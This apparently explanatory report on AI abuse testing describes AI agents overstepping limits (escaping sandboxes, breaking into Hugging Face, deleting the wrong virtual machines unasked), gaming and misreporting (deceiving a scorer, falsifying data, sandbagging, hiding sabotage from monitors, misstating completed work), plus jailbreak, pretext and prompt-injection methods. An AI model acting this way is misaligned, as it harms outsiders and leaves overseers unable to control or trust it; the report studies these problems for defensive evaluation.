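Monitoring also helps only if people act on it. The alarm on 27 June worked, and staff correctly identified its source, but they let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if an alert is severe enough to summon them and they can't establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under this rule, the responders in June would have had to stop the test, because they knew the alarm was real. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds.

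AISI is adding checks to confirm that agents can solve each task in the intended way. OpenAI also tries to repair broken tasks, but says it can't guarantee that every problem in its very large training runs is solvable. A developer can at least give agents an acceptable way to report that a task is broken.

Developers also have to check test environments built by other companies. Anthropic's own break-ins began with a misconfiguration in an outside contractor's exercises. Anthropic uses such partners because they provide more varied scenarios than it could build alone, so dropping them would make its tests worse. A developer could instead run a harmless program inside the contractor's environment before each batch of tests to check whether it can reach an outside server that the developer controls. The two companies should also agree on who watches the test and who can stop it.

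Finally, testers need to tell the people affected. AISI notified GitHub, which hosted the software project, before publishing its account, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left there and warn the users it had contacted. OpenAI told Hugging Face on 20 July, the day it made the connection, but by then Hugging Face had found the attack itself. Testers can't rely on victims to find attacks, as Anthropic's unnoticed break-ins showed.

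### Siren: a trap inside a second sandbox

Testers can avoid putting outsiders at risk when they study whether a model will leave its sandbox. In November 2026, Anthropic published a test called Siren, which puts agents into sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses and leaves something tempting outside. As ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) explains, an agent that gets out ends up in a second sandbox, cut off from the real world.

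Siren has more than 1,700 scenarios based on 26 sandboxes. Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026) describes how they work. The agent gets a routine system maintenance task, which in some scenarios it can't finish without leaving the sandbox. Each sandbox has a weakness that is easy to find, because Anthropic wants to measure whether the agent chooses to use it, not how well it can hack. Outside the sandbox, there might be a password, an important file or an imitation internet service. The instructions may urge the agent to search thoroughly or stress that the work is urgent, but they never give it permission to leave. Anthropic ran the test without the safeguards in its products.

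Anthropic distinguishes between looking or trying to reach outside the sandbox, using the bait, and using it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task would allow, which it calls misaligned use. Its four most recent models (Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Mythos 5.2) looked or tried to reach outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios, but misaligned use occurred in only 0.6% to 1.6%. The rate of misaligned use was 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. If a model is reported in the news to have "gone rogue" 1% of the time, that figure refers to misaligned use, and the same model may have looked or tried to reach outside twenty or more times as often.

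When Anthropic added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the agents' instructions, the models left the sandbox 68% to 96% less often. The rules included not using passwords unrelated to the task and stopping to tell someone if they need access they don't have. According to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*, with the rules in place the recent models still left in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter. Since the rules cut every model's rate by at least 68%, Mythos 5 must have left in roughly 70% of scenarios or more without them.

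A tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox also reduced departures, by 7 to 33 percentage points. This supports giving agents an acceptable alternative when they get stuck.

Clear rules are easy to write, and AISI's agents might have behaved better with them, but rules can't replace isolation. ExploitGym told agents to use only the specified flaw and warned that they would fail otherwise, and hundreds of agents responded by looking for ways to deceive the scorer.

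Anthropic warns that Siren's rates aren't estimates of how often its models would misbehave in ordinary use. It can't fully explain why the newer models do so much better, though it credits some of the improvement to training that discourages models from crossing boundaries. The newer models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, in 43% to 67% of scenarios, compared with 29% and 36% for the two older ones. Infobae reports that Anthropic doesn't know whether suspicion made the models more cautious or both traits came from training. Still, Mythos 5 did worst in Siren and also took most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's exercise, which is some evidence that Siren measures a real tendency.

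### What the law allows

It isn't clear who is liable when a test harms an outsider. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew that OpenAI was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive as believing that OpenAI had "no malicious intent". The article predicts that the incident will raise questions about liability and disclosure. Hacking laws generally deal with people who mean to break into a system, and nobody at OpenAI meant its agents to do so.

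For some abuse tests, a successful attempt is a crime. In the UK, it is illegal to make or possess sexual images of children, including AI-generated ones, and a developer who produced one to test a model could be prosecuted. In November 2025, the UK government announced an amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test whether models can produce such images. The amendment would also cover extreme pornography and intimate images made without the subject's consent.

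A developer without this kind of permission can still test whether a filter blocks a written request before any image exists. But the developer can't lawfully turn the filter off to see what the image model would produce, so it may not learn how much of the protection comes from the filter.

### Handling dangerous results

A successful abuse test leaves behind something an abuser would want, such as a working jailbreak, a stolen password or instructions for an attack. The shop's transcripts, for example, would show a thief which stories get refunds, so the shop should limit who can read them and delete any copies it doesn't need.

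A test environment needs a thorough cleaning between runs so that agents cannot use what earlier ones left behind. On 19 July, during OpenAI's incident, agents running on a different research model found secret keys and code that earlier agents had left in a part of the server that anyone inside could read. They used these to regain administrator access to the server, then took control of other OpenAI systems.

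Testers who find flaws in someone else's software should use coordinated disclosure. On 6 July, OpenAI reported the first flaw in its package server to JFrog, which makes the software, and later helped JFrog check the repairs.

### The strain on testers

Testing for abuse can also distress the people who do it. Content moderators see terrible things made by other people, but a red-teamer may also have to think of the abuse, write it convincingly and keep trying until the model complies. Someone who spends the day playing a man grooming a child, or a teenager planning suicide, may find it hard to stop thinking about it after work.

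In its November 2025 announcement, the UK government promised to bring together experts to design safeguards for the new tests, both to prevent illegal images from leaking and to support the testers' wellbeing.

An employer can let testers decline subjects without giving a reason, limit the hours they spend on the worst material, and offer counselling that is kept confidential from their managers. Software can blur images until a tester chooses to view them. These measures should extend to crowdworkers and contractors, who may have nobody at the company to turn to.

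AI models can take over much of the writing and grading, but people still have to check the grader's decisions, which means reading some of the worst responses.

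## How well do results predict behaviour after release?

Developers accept the cost and risk of testing because they want to know how a system will behave once people use it. Even a perfectly run test can give a wrong picture of this. The test cases may differ from what real users ask, and the model may detect the test and behave differently. Attackers also study a system after its release and change their methods.

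The online shop could meet all of these problems. Suppose its refund agent passes the test after granting 4 undeserved refunds in 200 attempts. In nearly all of those attempts, the testers claimed that a parcel was missing, but most dishonest customers claim that an item arrived broken. The fictitious orders were numbered TEST-001 to TEST-200, which may have made the agent stricter. A month after the launch, a forum user posts a false story that gets refunds, and hundreds of people copy it.

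### What a score measures

Many things developers want to measure, such as harmlessness or skill at reasoning, are constructs, which can't be measured directly the way height can. A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence about the construct. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two classic signs of validity. Scores on different tests of the same construct should rise and fall together, and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of other things. If the shop's "fraud resistance" score rises only when the agent also refuses more of the honest customers, the test is probably measuring a general reluctance to pay.

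For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the papers presented any evidence of construct validity. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Most papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested, and Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as an example.

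They also found that 12.3% of the papers took their questions only from easily available material, and another 27.0% did so in part. This can make a test unrepresentative in ways its designers don't notice. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers. The shop would make a similar mistake if it built its test from complaints employees happened to keep, which are probably the memorable ones.

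The review covers benchmarks published up to 2024, so it can't show how good companies' private tests are. It also records whether researchers offered evidence of validity, not whether their benchmarks predicted anything, so a benchmark without such evidence could still be a good predictor.

Batalis (2026) argues in *What Did We Actually Measure?* that people should read an AI safety evaluation the way scientists read an experiment, by asking what it measured and what claims the measurement supports. Someone who can't name the capital of Laos may still pick Vientiane from a list of four cities, so multiple-choice and open questions give different evidence about what that person knows. Similarly, finding errors planted in a published laboratory protocol doesn't show that a model can help a user whose own experiment has failed. Batalis doesn't intend this as a criticism of evaluations, because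 even a well-run experiment can have a narrow result, and knowing how narrow it is helps people decide what to test next.

On this reading, the shop's result supports the claim that one version of the agent paid in 4 of 200 particular attempts. To predict how often the agent will pay dishonest customers, the shop needs to know what those customers write. Its records of past conversations are the obvious place to look.

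### Replaying old conversations

OpenAI uses such records in a method called deployment simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes the method's five steps.

1. They take a random sample of recent conversations between users and an older model, with identifying details removed, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
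2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated auditor searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. A grader, itself a language model, labels each reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies with a given label is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same grader labels real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

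The forecast depends on random sampling. OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which produced the GPT-5.6 scores for gore and other categories, can show whether a new model handles hard cases better or worse, but not how often such cases come up.

The shop could do this with 10,000 old customer conversations, in a copy of the system that can't pay anyone. It should run both the old and new agents through the simulation. If the old agent makes 20 improper promises and the new one makes 30, a flaw in the simulation is less likely to explain the difference, because it would usually affect both agents.

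### How accurate have the forecasts been?

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and fixed the forecasts before looking at what the released model had done. (The forecasts did include a change to the software made after the release, so they were not strictly made in advance.)

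OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures a forecast's error by dividing the larger of the forecast and real rates by the smaller, so a forecast of twice the real rate and a forecast of half of it both have an error of 2. The median error across the releases was 1.5. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000, a forecast with the median error would have been about 15 or 7 in 100,000.

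The simulation also predicted well whether a problem would become more or less common. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, its predictions had the right direction 12 times. Predictions based on the challenging prompts were right in 7 of the 13, only slightly better than chance.

However, the simulation did not beat a forecast that nothing would change. Williams and colleagues had preregistered the hypothesis that it would, but their data did not support it. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was closer than the old rate for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Many of the rates had barely changed, so the no-change forecast was hard to beat. The rates of 11 kinds changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of these. Developers most need to know about these larger changes, but they can't tell before release which rates will change that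 much.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The researchers then simulated GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations, so that only the software differed. They concluded that mismatches between the simulation and the live product caused most of their largest errors. If the two had matched perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can fix software more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

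Calculator hacking is also the main evidence that the auditor in step 3 works. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later audited a simulation of that release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour. But this was a single, fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

The same grader labels the replies before and after release, so a good match shows only that the forecast predicted the grader's count. If the grader misses half of all harassment in both sets of conversations, the forecast can match the measured rate exactly even though the true rate is twice as high.

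### What the GPT-5.6 figures establish

OpenAI used the method before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, replaying conversations that users had held with GPT-5.5. It estimated that about 8.6 per 100,000 of Sol's replies would violate its harassment policy. It also predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies, and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. On average, it expected Sol to violate the content policies about as often as GPT-5.5. These rates are for the model alone, and other safeguards might stop some of the violating replies.

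OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5, compared the results with that model's real conversations, and found a median error of 1.2. If the harassment forecast is about that accurate, the real rate will be between 7 and 10 in 100,000. But half of the categories had larger errors, mostly the rarer ones, and the comparison doesn't account for changes in what users ask once they have the new model.

The rise in sexual content may be due to chance. If each simulation covered 100,000 replies, GPT-5.5 would have had 50 violations and Sol 70. Chance would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time if the two models were equally prone to violations. OpenAI counted a change as significant if this probability was below 10%, rather than the usual 5%. It found two significant changes, but it tested several categories without correcting for the number of tests. With nine independent categories and no real changes,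 there would be a 61% chance of at least one false alarm and a 23% chance of two or more.

Its other tests don't resolve this. On challenging prompts about sexual content, 94.8% of Sol's responses were acceptable, slightly more than GPT-5.5's 94.4%. The simulation has a better record of predicting direction, but that record covers changes of at least 1.5 times, and this one is 1.4 times. The improvement on mental health is easier to believe because it also appeared in a separate test with simulated users, where the share of acceptable replies rose from 82.0% to 99.1%.

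The forecast is decent evidence that Sol would not be much worse than GPT-5.5 in ordinary conversations. It doesn't establish that Sol produces more forbidden sexual content, but OpenAI was right to report the possibility, because even an increase of 0.02 percentage points would mean 20,000 extra violations in 100 million replies.

OpenAI could not fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had changed its simulation software too much since making them. It says it will prioritise such checks. An unchecked forecast is not much better than an ordinary test score. A developer could avoid the problem by keeping the old version of the software until it has compared the forecasts with real use.

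OpenAI partly checked a forecast for coding agents against actual use. Its simulation, which replayed its own employees' work, predicted that Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to more often than GPT-5.5 would. When OpenAI monitored Sol's actual use inside the company, it saw increases of similar size. In one case, a user had authorised Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, shut down programs running on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work may have been lost. The agreement between forecast and use is useful but isn't independent confirmation, since some of the replayed work came from employees already using an early version of Sol.

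### What a replay leaves out

Deployment simulation is poorly suited to abuse testing because most people in a random sample are honest. If 2% of refund claims are dishonest, a sample of 1,000 past claims contains only about 20 attempts at fraud, and those customers were trying to persuade the old agent. The simulation also regenerates only one reply, so it doesn't test the new agent against customers who would try again after a refusal.

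The method can also miss rare but serious failures. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as a supplement to red-teaming and tests of extreme cases.

Outsiders mostly can't get the method's full accuracy, because they don't have the private conversations. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, as a substitute. The average error was 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 63.9% of the time. An outside auditor could use WildChat to look for large problems, but not to dispute a developer's figure of 0.07%.

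### When the model notices the test

A model may realise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examines both a model's ability to tell tests from real use and its propensity to do so. A model might recognise a test when asked, but never consider the question while it works.

Williams and colleagues asked copies of GPT-5.2 to judge whether conversations were tests. The copies labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For six groups of traditional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. The copies mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions.

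The researchers also looked for what OpenAI calls metagaming, which is reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the story of the task, such as how a grader will score the answer. GPT-5.2 did this in 0.12% of real conversations, but in 62% of tests for scheming and 76% of tests for cheating.

Metagaming also became more common as OpenAI trained its o3 model and later ones to be more capable. Training a model to behave well can add to the problem. A researcher who worked with OpenAI on o3 reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, that some of this training at least doubled evaluation awareness. Schoen and Nitishinskaya write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) that such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

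Models can recognise replays of agents' work more easily than replays of chats because the tools are simulated. OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor flagged seriously objectionable actions in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The difference is too large to be chance, but it may have arisen because Astra behaved better when it suspected a test. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work.

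To check whether suspicion of being tested explained Astra's advantage, OpenAI left out every task in which either model had mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so openly stated suspicion is unlikely to explain the advantage. However, the check can't remove runs in which a model suspected a test without writing it down, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is generally less revealing than Sol's.

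Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, was more cautious about its results for Astra. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for Sol. But Astra mentioned being in a test in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one setting and 50.6% at a higher one. Because of this awareness, and because it had only three days for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

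A model can behave worse in a test than in real use, although people usually worry that it will behave better when it notices a test. OpenAI reported such a case in late 2026, in a study of how models respond to warnings, such as a message denying them access to a file. Models that did a lot of metagaming respected these warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. OpenAI's experiments suggest that this is partly because of what a model thinks the test is for. For instance, a model might try to get around a locked file if it thinks the file is a puzzle, but leave a real colleague's file alone.

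The tests still had some value, because models that scored better on them also tended to do better in real use. Before Astra's release, OpenAI ran a test of this kind in which Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The later finding about real use supports concluding that Astra respects warnings more than Sol does, but not predicting that Astra will ignore 19% of the warnings it encounters there.

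A tester can't correct for evaluation awareness by assuming that real behaviour will be somewhat worse than the score, because it can also be better. The shop would do better to remove the clues, for example by numbering its fictitious orders like real ones, and then check a sample of the agent's decisions after launch.

### What people and agents did after the tests

Attackers keep working after a developer finishes testing. The AI Security Institute kept finding universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 after OpenAI's fixes, so a low attack success rate at launch applies only to the attacks known by then.

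Abuse found after release shows which attacks developers had anticipated. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in an espionage campaign against about 30 organisations. The hackers succeeded in a few cases. They told Claude it was helping a legitimate security firm test its defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

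Testers already knew both tricks. Giving a false but respectable reason for a request is one of the first things red-teamers try, and developers already used long conversations to look for harm that no single message reveals. Before release, testers have a much harder time reproducing a skilled team that builds its own software around the model and runs it against real companies for days.

With GPT-3, by contrast, OpenAI had not anticipated the spam for medical products, so more testing for the harms already on its list would not have revealed it.

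Tests have also given partial warnings. In its report on GPT-5.6, dated 9 July 2026, OpenAI warned that the models went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Two days later, agents running on Sol and an unreleased research model broke into Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI had identified the tendency but had not foreseen that hundreds of agents would encourage one another. The report also said that Sol had been unable to carry out complete attacks on well-defended targets by itself. That may still be true, since the research model did most of the damage, but a test of one model working alone is weak evidence of what a large group of agents can do.

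OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work for long periods. During limited use by employees, it failed on longer tasks in new ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, and added monitoring of whole tasks before letting some employees use the model again.

Testers have since turned several real incidents into tests. One uses the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test involved in the Hugging Face attack, and hides a second copy of the flag in a nearby system that the agent has no permission to attack. Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of runs at its highest setting, and Astra never did. The AI Security Institute built another test from cases where agents had tried to insert malicious code into public software. Astra attacked targets outside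 the exercise in 60 of 499 simulated runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this affected Astra's behaviour.

On this evidence, abuse tests have been fairly good at predicting familiar harms and tricks, such as hacking under a false pretext. They have been worse at predicting which abuses would be common, and they have missed failures that depend on many steps, many agents or an unusual setting.

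Even this comparison is incomplete, because developers can report only the abuse they notice, and they choose which cases to publish. A type of abuse that testers never thought of may also be one that nobody is monitoring for. If a safeguard deters criminals altogether, there is no incident to record, so successful predictions are hard to count too. The shop has an advantage because it can ask the courier and the warehouse about a random sample of the refunds its agent paid, including those that nobody found suspicious. It can then compare the share that were undeserved with the rate in its tests.

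## How do findings decide a release?

When a team finishes testing, it has a list of findings, each describing a way the system failed. The team ranks the findings, decides what to do about each one, retests whatever it has changed, and works out how much risk is left. Then somebody decides whether to release the system.

### Fix, restrict or accept

The online shop can rank its findings by severity and by reach, the number of people who could exploit a failure or suffer from it. For each finding, the shop can fix the fault, restrict the agent to reduce the harm, or accept the fault. The findings below are invented.

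| Finding | Severity | Reach | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false note on an order gets the agent to disclose a customer's address | Could endanger someone's life | 12 employees can write notes | Fix before release |
| An instruction planted in an email gets an undeserved refund | About $85 each time | Anyone who can send an email | Fix before release |
| The agent can't recognise cracked glass in photographs | Honest customers don't get refunds | About 30 customers a month | Restrict: employees handle claims for glass |
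| The agent recites its refund rules when asked | Very little damage | Every customer | Accept |

The address comes first because of its severity, even though only 12 people could exploit it. The planted instruction is second because of how far it could spread. If it works in 15% of attempts and 40 people try it in a month, the shop loses about $510. If somebody posts the trick online and 2,000 people try it, the loss rises to $25,500.

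Restricting the agent is often quicker than fixing it. Engineers might need months to improve how the agent reads photographs, but the shop can start sending claims for glass to an employee straight away, though this makes service slower. When the shop accepts a failure, it should record who accepted it, why, and what would make the shop reconsider. For instance, the agent's reciting of its rules would matter more if the shop later added rules for spotting fraud.

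### A fix that fails on variants

Suppose the shop's engineers try to stop planted instructions with a filter that deletes any sentence telling the agent to pay from incoming emails. They rerun the original email 50 times, and the agent never pays. A colleague then tries some variants and an honest customer's email.

| Case, 50 runs each | Refunds before any fix | With the filter | With proof required instead |
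|---|---|---|---|
| Original email | 31 | 0 | 0 |
| Same instruction, reworded | 28 | 9 | 0 |
| Same instruction, in an attachment | 24 | 23 | 0 |
| Same instruction, in Portuguese | 27 | 25 | 0 |
| Honest customer whose parcel is lost | 49 | 34 | 48 |

The filter only recognised particular English wording in the body of an email, so it did almost nothing to stop attacks in attachments or in Portuguese. It also deleted honest customers' requests for refunds. A team that reran only the original email would have missed these problems and closed the finding.

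In the last column, the engineers removed the filter and made the payment software require a courier's record of the loss or evidence of damage. This works on every variant because it doesn't depend on how the attacker phrases the instruction. The agent may still try to pay, though. The team should count these attempts as well as the refunds, because an agent that obeys strangers' emails would be dangerous if the shop later gave it another tool.

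Someone other than the engineer who made the fix should write the variants and hold some back for the final retest. Otherwise the engineer may unintentionally build a fix that works only on the cases they have seen. NIST also recommends considering another round of red-teaming before release if the developer has added safeguards.

### Residual risk and signing off

The shop can now describe its residual risk. No planted instruction got a refund in 200 attempts, so the true rate for attacks of these four kinds is probably below 1.5%. The agent still can't judge photographs of glass, and nobody has tested it in languages other than English and Portuguese. Gaps in testing are easy to leave out of a report, but the person deciding on the release needs to know about them.

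NIST suggests leaving a margin of safety between the estimated risk and the risk the developer will accept, because attackers will keep learning after the release. If the shop could tolerate losing $2,000 a month to fraud, it might release the agent only if it expected to lose less than $1,000. NIST recommends a larger margin when the harm is more severe or the estimate less certain. If the risk is still too high, the developer should consider a more limited release, more safeguards, or a delay to get a better estimate.

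Whoever signs off on a release should have the authority to block it and should record the reasons for the decision. NIST also wants developers to publish their methods and results in as much detail as they can without making the safeguards ineffective. The shop could publish its failure rates and the kinds of attack it tried, but keep the emails private.

### What is a safety case?

A developer of a large model may have hundreds of findings, too many to weigh separately. One way to combine them is a safety case, a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable in a particular use. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) takes its definition of a safety case from a UK Ministry of Defence standard and describes two kinds for misuse. In an inability case, the developer argues that the model can't help with the harm. In a control case, the developer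 accepts that it can, but argues that safeguards prevent people from using that capability.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for building the second kind of argument:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and who might attempt it.
2. List the safeguards, including those that keep attackers from getting access and those that stop them once they have it.
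3. Gather evidence that the safeguards work, with outsiders collecting or reviewing some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

Using findings to decide a release is the last and hardest step. A red team may report that it took 30 hours to find a jailbreak, but the developer can't tell from that whether 30 hours would deter anybody. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* introduces a possible answer, which Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) develop in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*.

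In one hypothetical case, a developer has a model that could help novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of requests that a novice would need the model to answer. Paid red-teamers then try to get answers despite the safeguards, and the developer records how many requests each of them gets answered over time. A grader scores every answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the unguarded model's answer.

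The developer doesn't ban the red-teamers' accounts during this test, because testers who kept losing accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. Instead, it tells them when it would have banned them and adds the time it would take to get a new account, which a separate team measures.

### Turning delay into risk

This test measures the delay that safeguards cause. To find out how much harm the delay prevents, Clymer and colleagues estimate the yearly risk as:

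risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from each success, p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds after time t, and f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend. The integral is the average chance of success. Safeguards reduce this average by making attempts take longer. If an attacker spends two months getting past the safeguards, his chance of success after three months is the same as it would have been after one month with the unguarded model.

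Suppose there are 10 attempts a year, each success causes $1 billion of damage, and safeguards triple the time everything takes. These figures and the chances of success in this example are invented.

| Time the attacker will spend | Share of attackers | Success with no AI | Success with unguarded AI | Success with guarded AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 50% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| 3 months | 40% | 1% | 5% | 1% |
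| 12 months | 10% | 5% | 20% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.9% | 4.5% | 1.0% |

The expected damage is $90 million a year with no AI, $450 million with the unguarded model and $100 million with the guarded one. Releasing the guarded model would therefore add $10 million a year, and releasing the unguarded one would add $360 million. If the developer's threshold is $20 million a year in added damage, it can release the model only with its safeguards.

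However, the answer depends heavily on how patient attackers are. If 30% would spend a year on an attempt and only 30% would give up after a month, the guarded model adds $30 million and fails, although the safeguards are no worse. Red-teamers can measure how long a safeguard takes to evade, but not how long a terrorist would persist. Clymer and colleagues leave this to expert judgement and call their calculation a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters". They think an uncertain model is usually better than none. That seems right as long as the developer publishes the assumptions, so that others can see which ones the decision depends on.

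### Where the tests fit into the argument

The calculation is only part of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues break the overall claim, that the model doesn't raise the risk above the threshold, into smaller claims that people can check. The main ones are:

- The model could raise the risk that much only by helping novices along one particular route.
- The tests don't underestimate the risk.
- If the risk starts rising towards the threshold, the developer will bring it down within a month.
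- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is available.

Abuse tests provide most of the evidence for the second claim. For that evidence to be sound, the test requests have to resemble what real attackers would ask, and the red-teamers have to be at least as skilled, well equipped and motivated as real novices. The safeguards in the test must also be no stronger than those in the released product.

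Failure analysis can show how any of these claims might be false. In the imagined system, classifiers block and log harmful requests, and the developer bans users who have too many suspicious requests. A jailbreak that fools the classifiers also prevents the ban, so bans add no separate defence against it. The test accounts for this because a red-teamer who is never detected gets no extra time added. A developer who tested the two safeguards separately and multiplied the results would overestimate the protection. The shop would make the same mistake if it overlooked the delivery record shared by its agent and its employee.

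To support the one-month deadline, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly made all the safeguards useless. In their example, the yearly risk took three months to pass the threshold, because attackers still needed time to do the rest of the work. They admit that a month would be too slow for a harm that someone could cause within days. This kind of safety case also works badly for harms that need only a few answers from the model.

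The safety case assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, partly because models in 2025 did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to pass safety testing. That reason is now weaker. Newer models mention much more often that they may be in a test, so a developer writing the case now would need better evidence. The stronger reason is that helping a novice cause a disaster would be unlikely to serve a model's own hidden goals.

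### GPT-5.6: repair and release

OpenAI classed its GPT-5.6 models as High risk in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, one level below Critical, the highest level in its safety rules. During the red-teaming campaign before release, OpenAI reproduced the jailbreaks that testers reported, changed the safeguards and retested them. It released the models in July, although AISI still expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

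OpenAI had two main reasons. It argued that severe harm requires a chain of successful steps, and that its safeguards would still stop an attacker who completed one step. Its tests also suggested that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and repairing security flaws than at exploiting them, so wide access would help defenders. OpenAI warned that this advantage might shrink as models get better at attacking.

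OpenAI also added restrictions. It says the cybersecurity safeguards on Sol, the largest model, blocked roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those on earlier models. It expected the safeguards to obstruct some legitimate work, so it let users retry blocked requests on a less capable model and let vetted security researchers apply for looser restrictions. If an account looked suspicious, OpenAI could restrict it further or close it. OpenAI planned to continue automated red-teaming after the release.

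Like the shop's email filter, the repairs dealt with particular attacks but not their variants. OpenAI's decision therefore relied heavily on the other safeguards and on its view of what attackers could do. That may have been reasonable, but a safety case like the one Clymer and colleagues describe would also need to include how long a real attacker takes to find a jailbreak, which the campaign didn't measure.

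### GPT-6 Astra: release with restrictions

On 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI limited the full cybersecurity capabilities to a small group of testers.

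OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that they no longer worked, and searched for new ones with its latest automated attackers. It trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as possibly dangerous. It also began monitoring all of Astra's tool use for signs that the model itself was misbehaving, which used a lot of computing power.

However, the same tests showed that this monitoring might be less reliable than before. Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write incriminating things in its reasoning. When OpenAI told it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly on tests without the monitors detecting it, and it could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI released Astra partly because it had stayed within security boundaries better than Sol in other tests.

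AISI's results complicate that argument. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, AISI found that Astra was more likely than Sol or GPT-5.5 to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both sets of results may be right, since a model can respect an explicit barrier and still overreach when nobody has set one. AISI's test supports this explanation, because Astra rarely attacked outside targets when its instructions more clearly ruled out internet access. But this means Astra's safety depends partly on users writing careful instructions, and many won't.

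### GPT-6.1 Astra: no public release

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a Wall Street Journal report, says the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also carried on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

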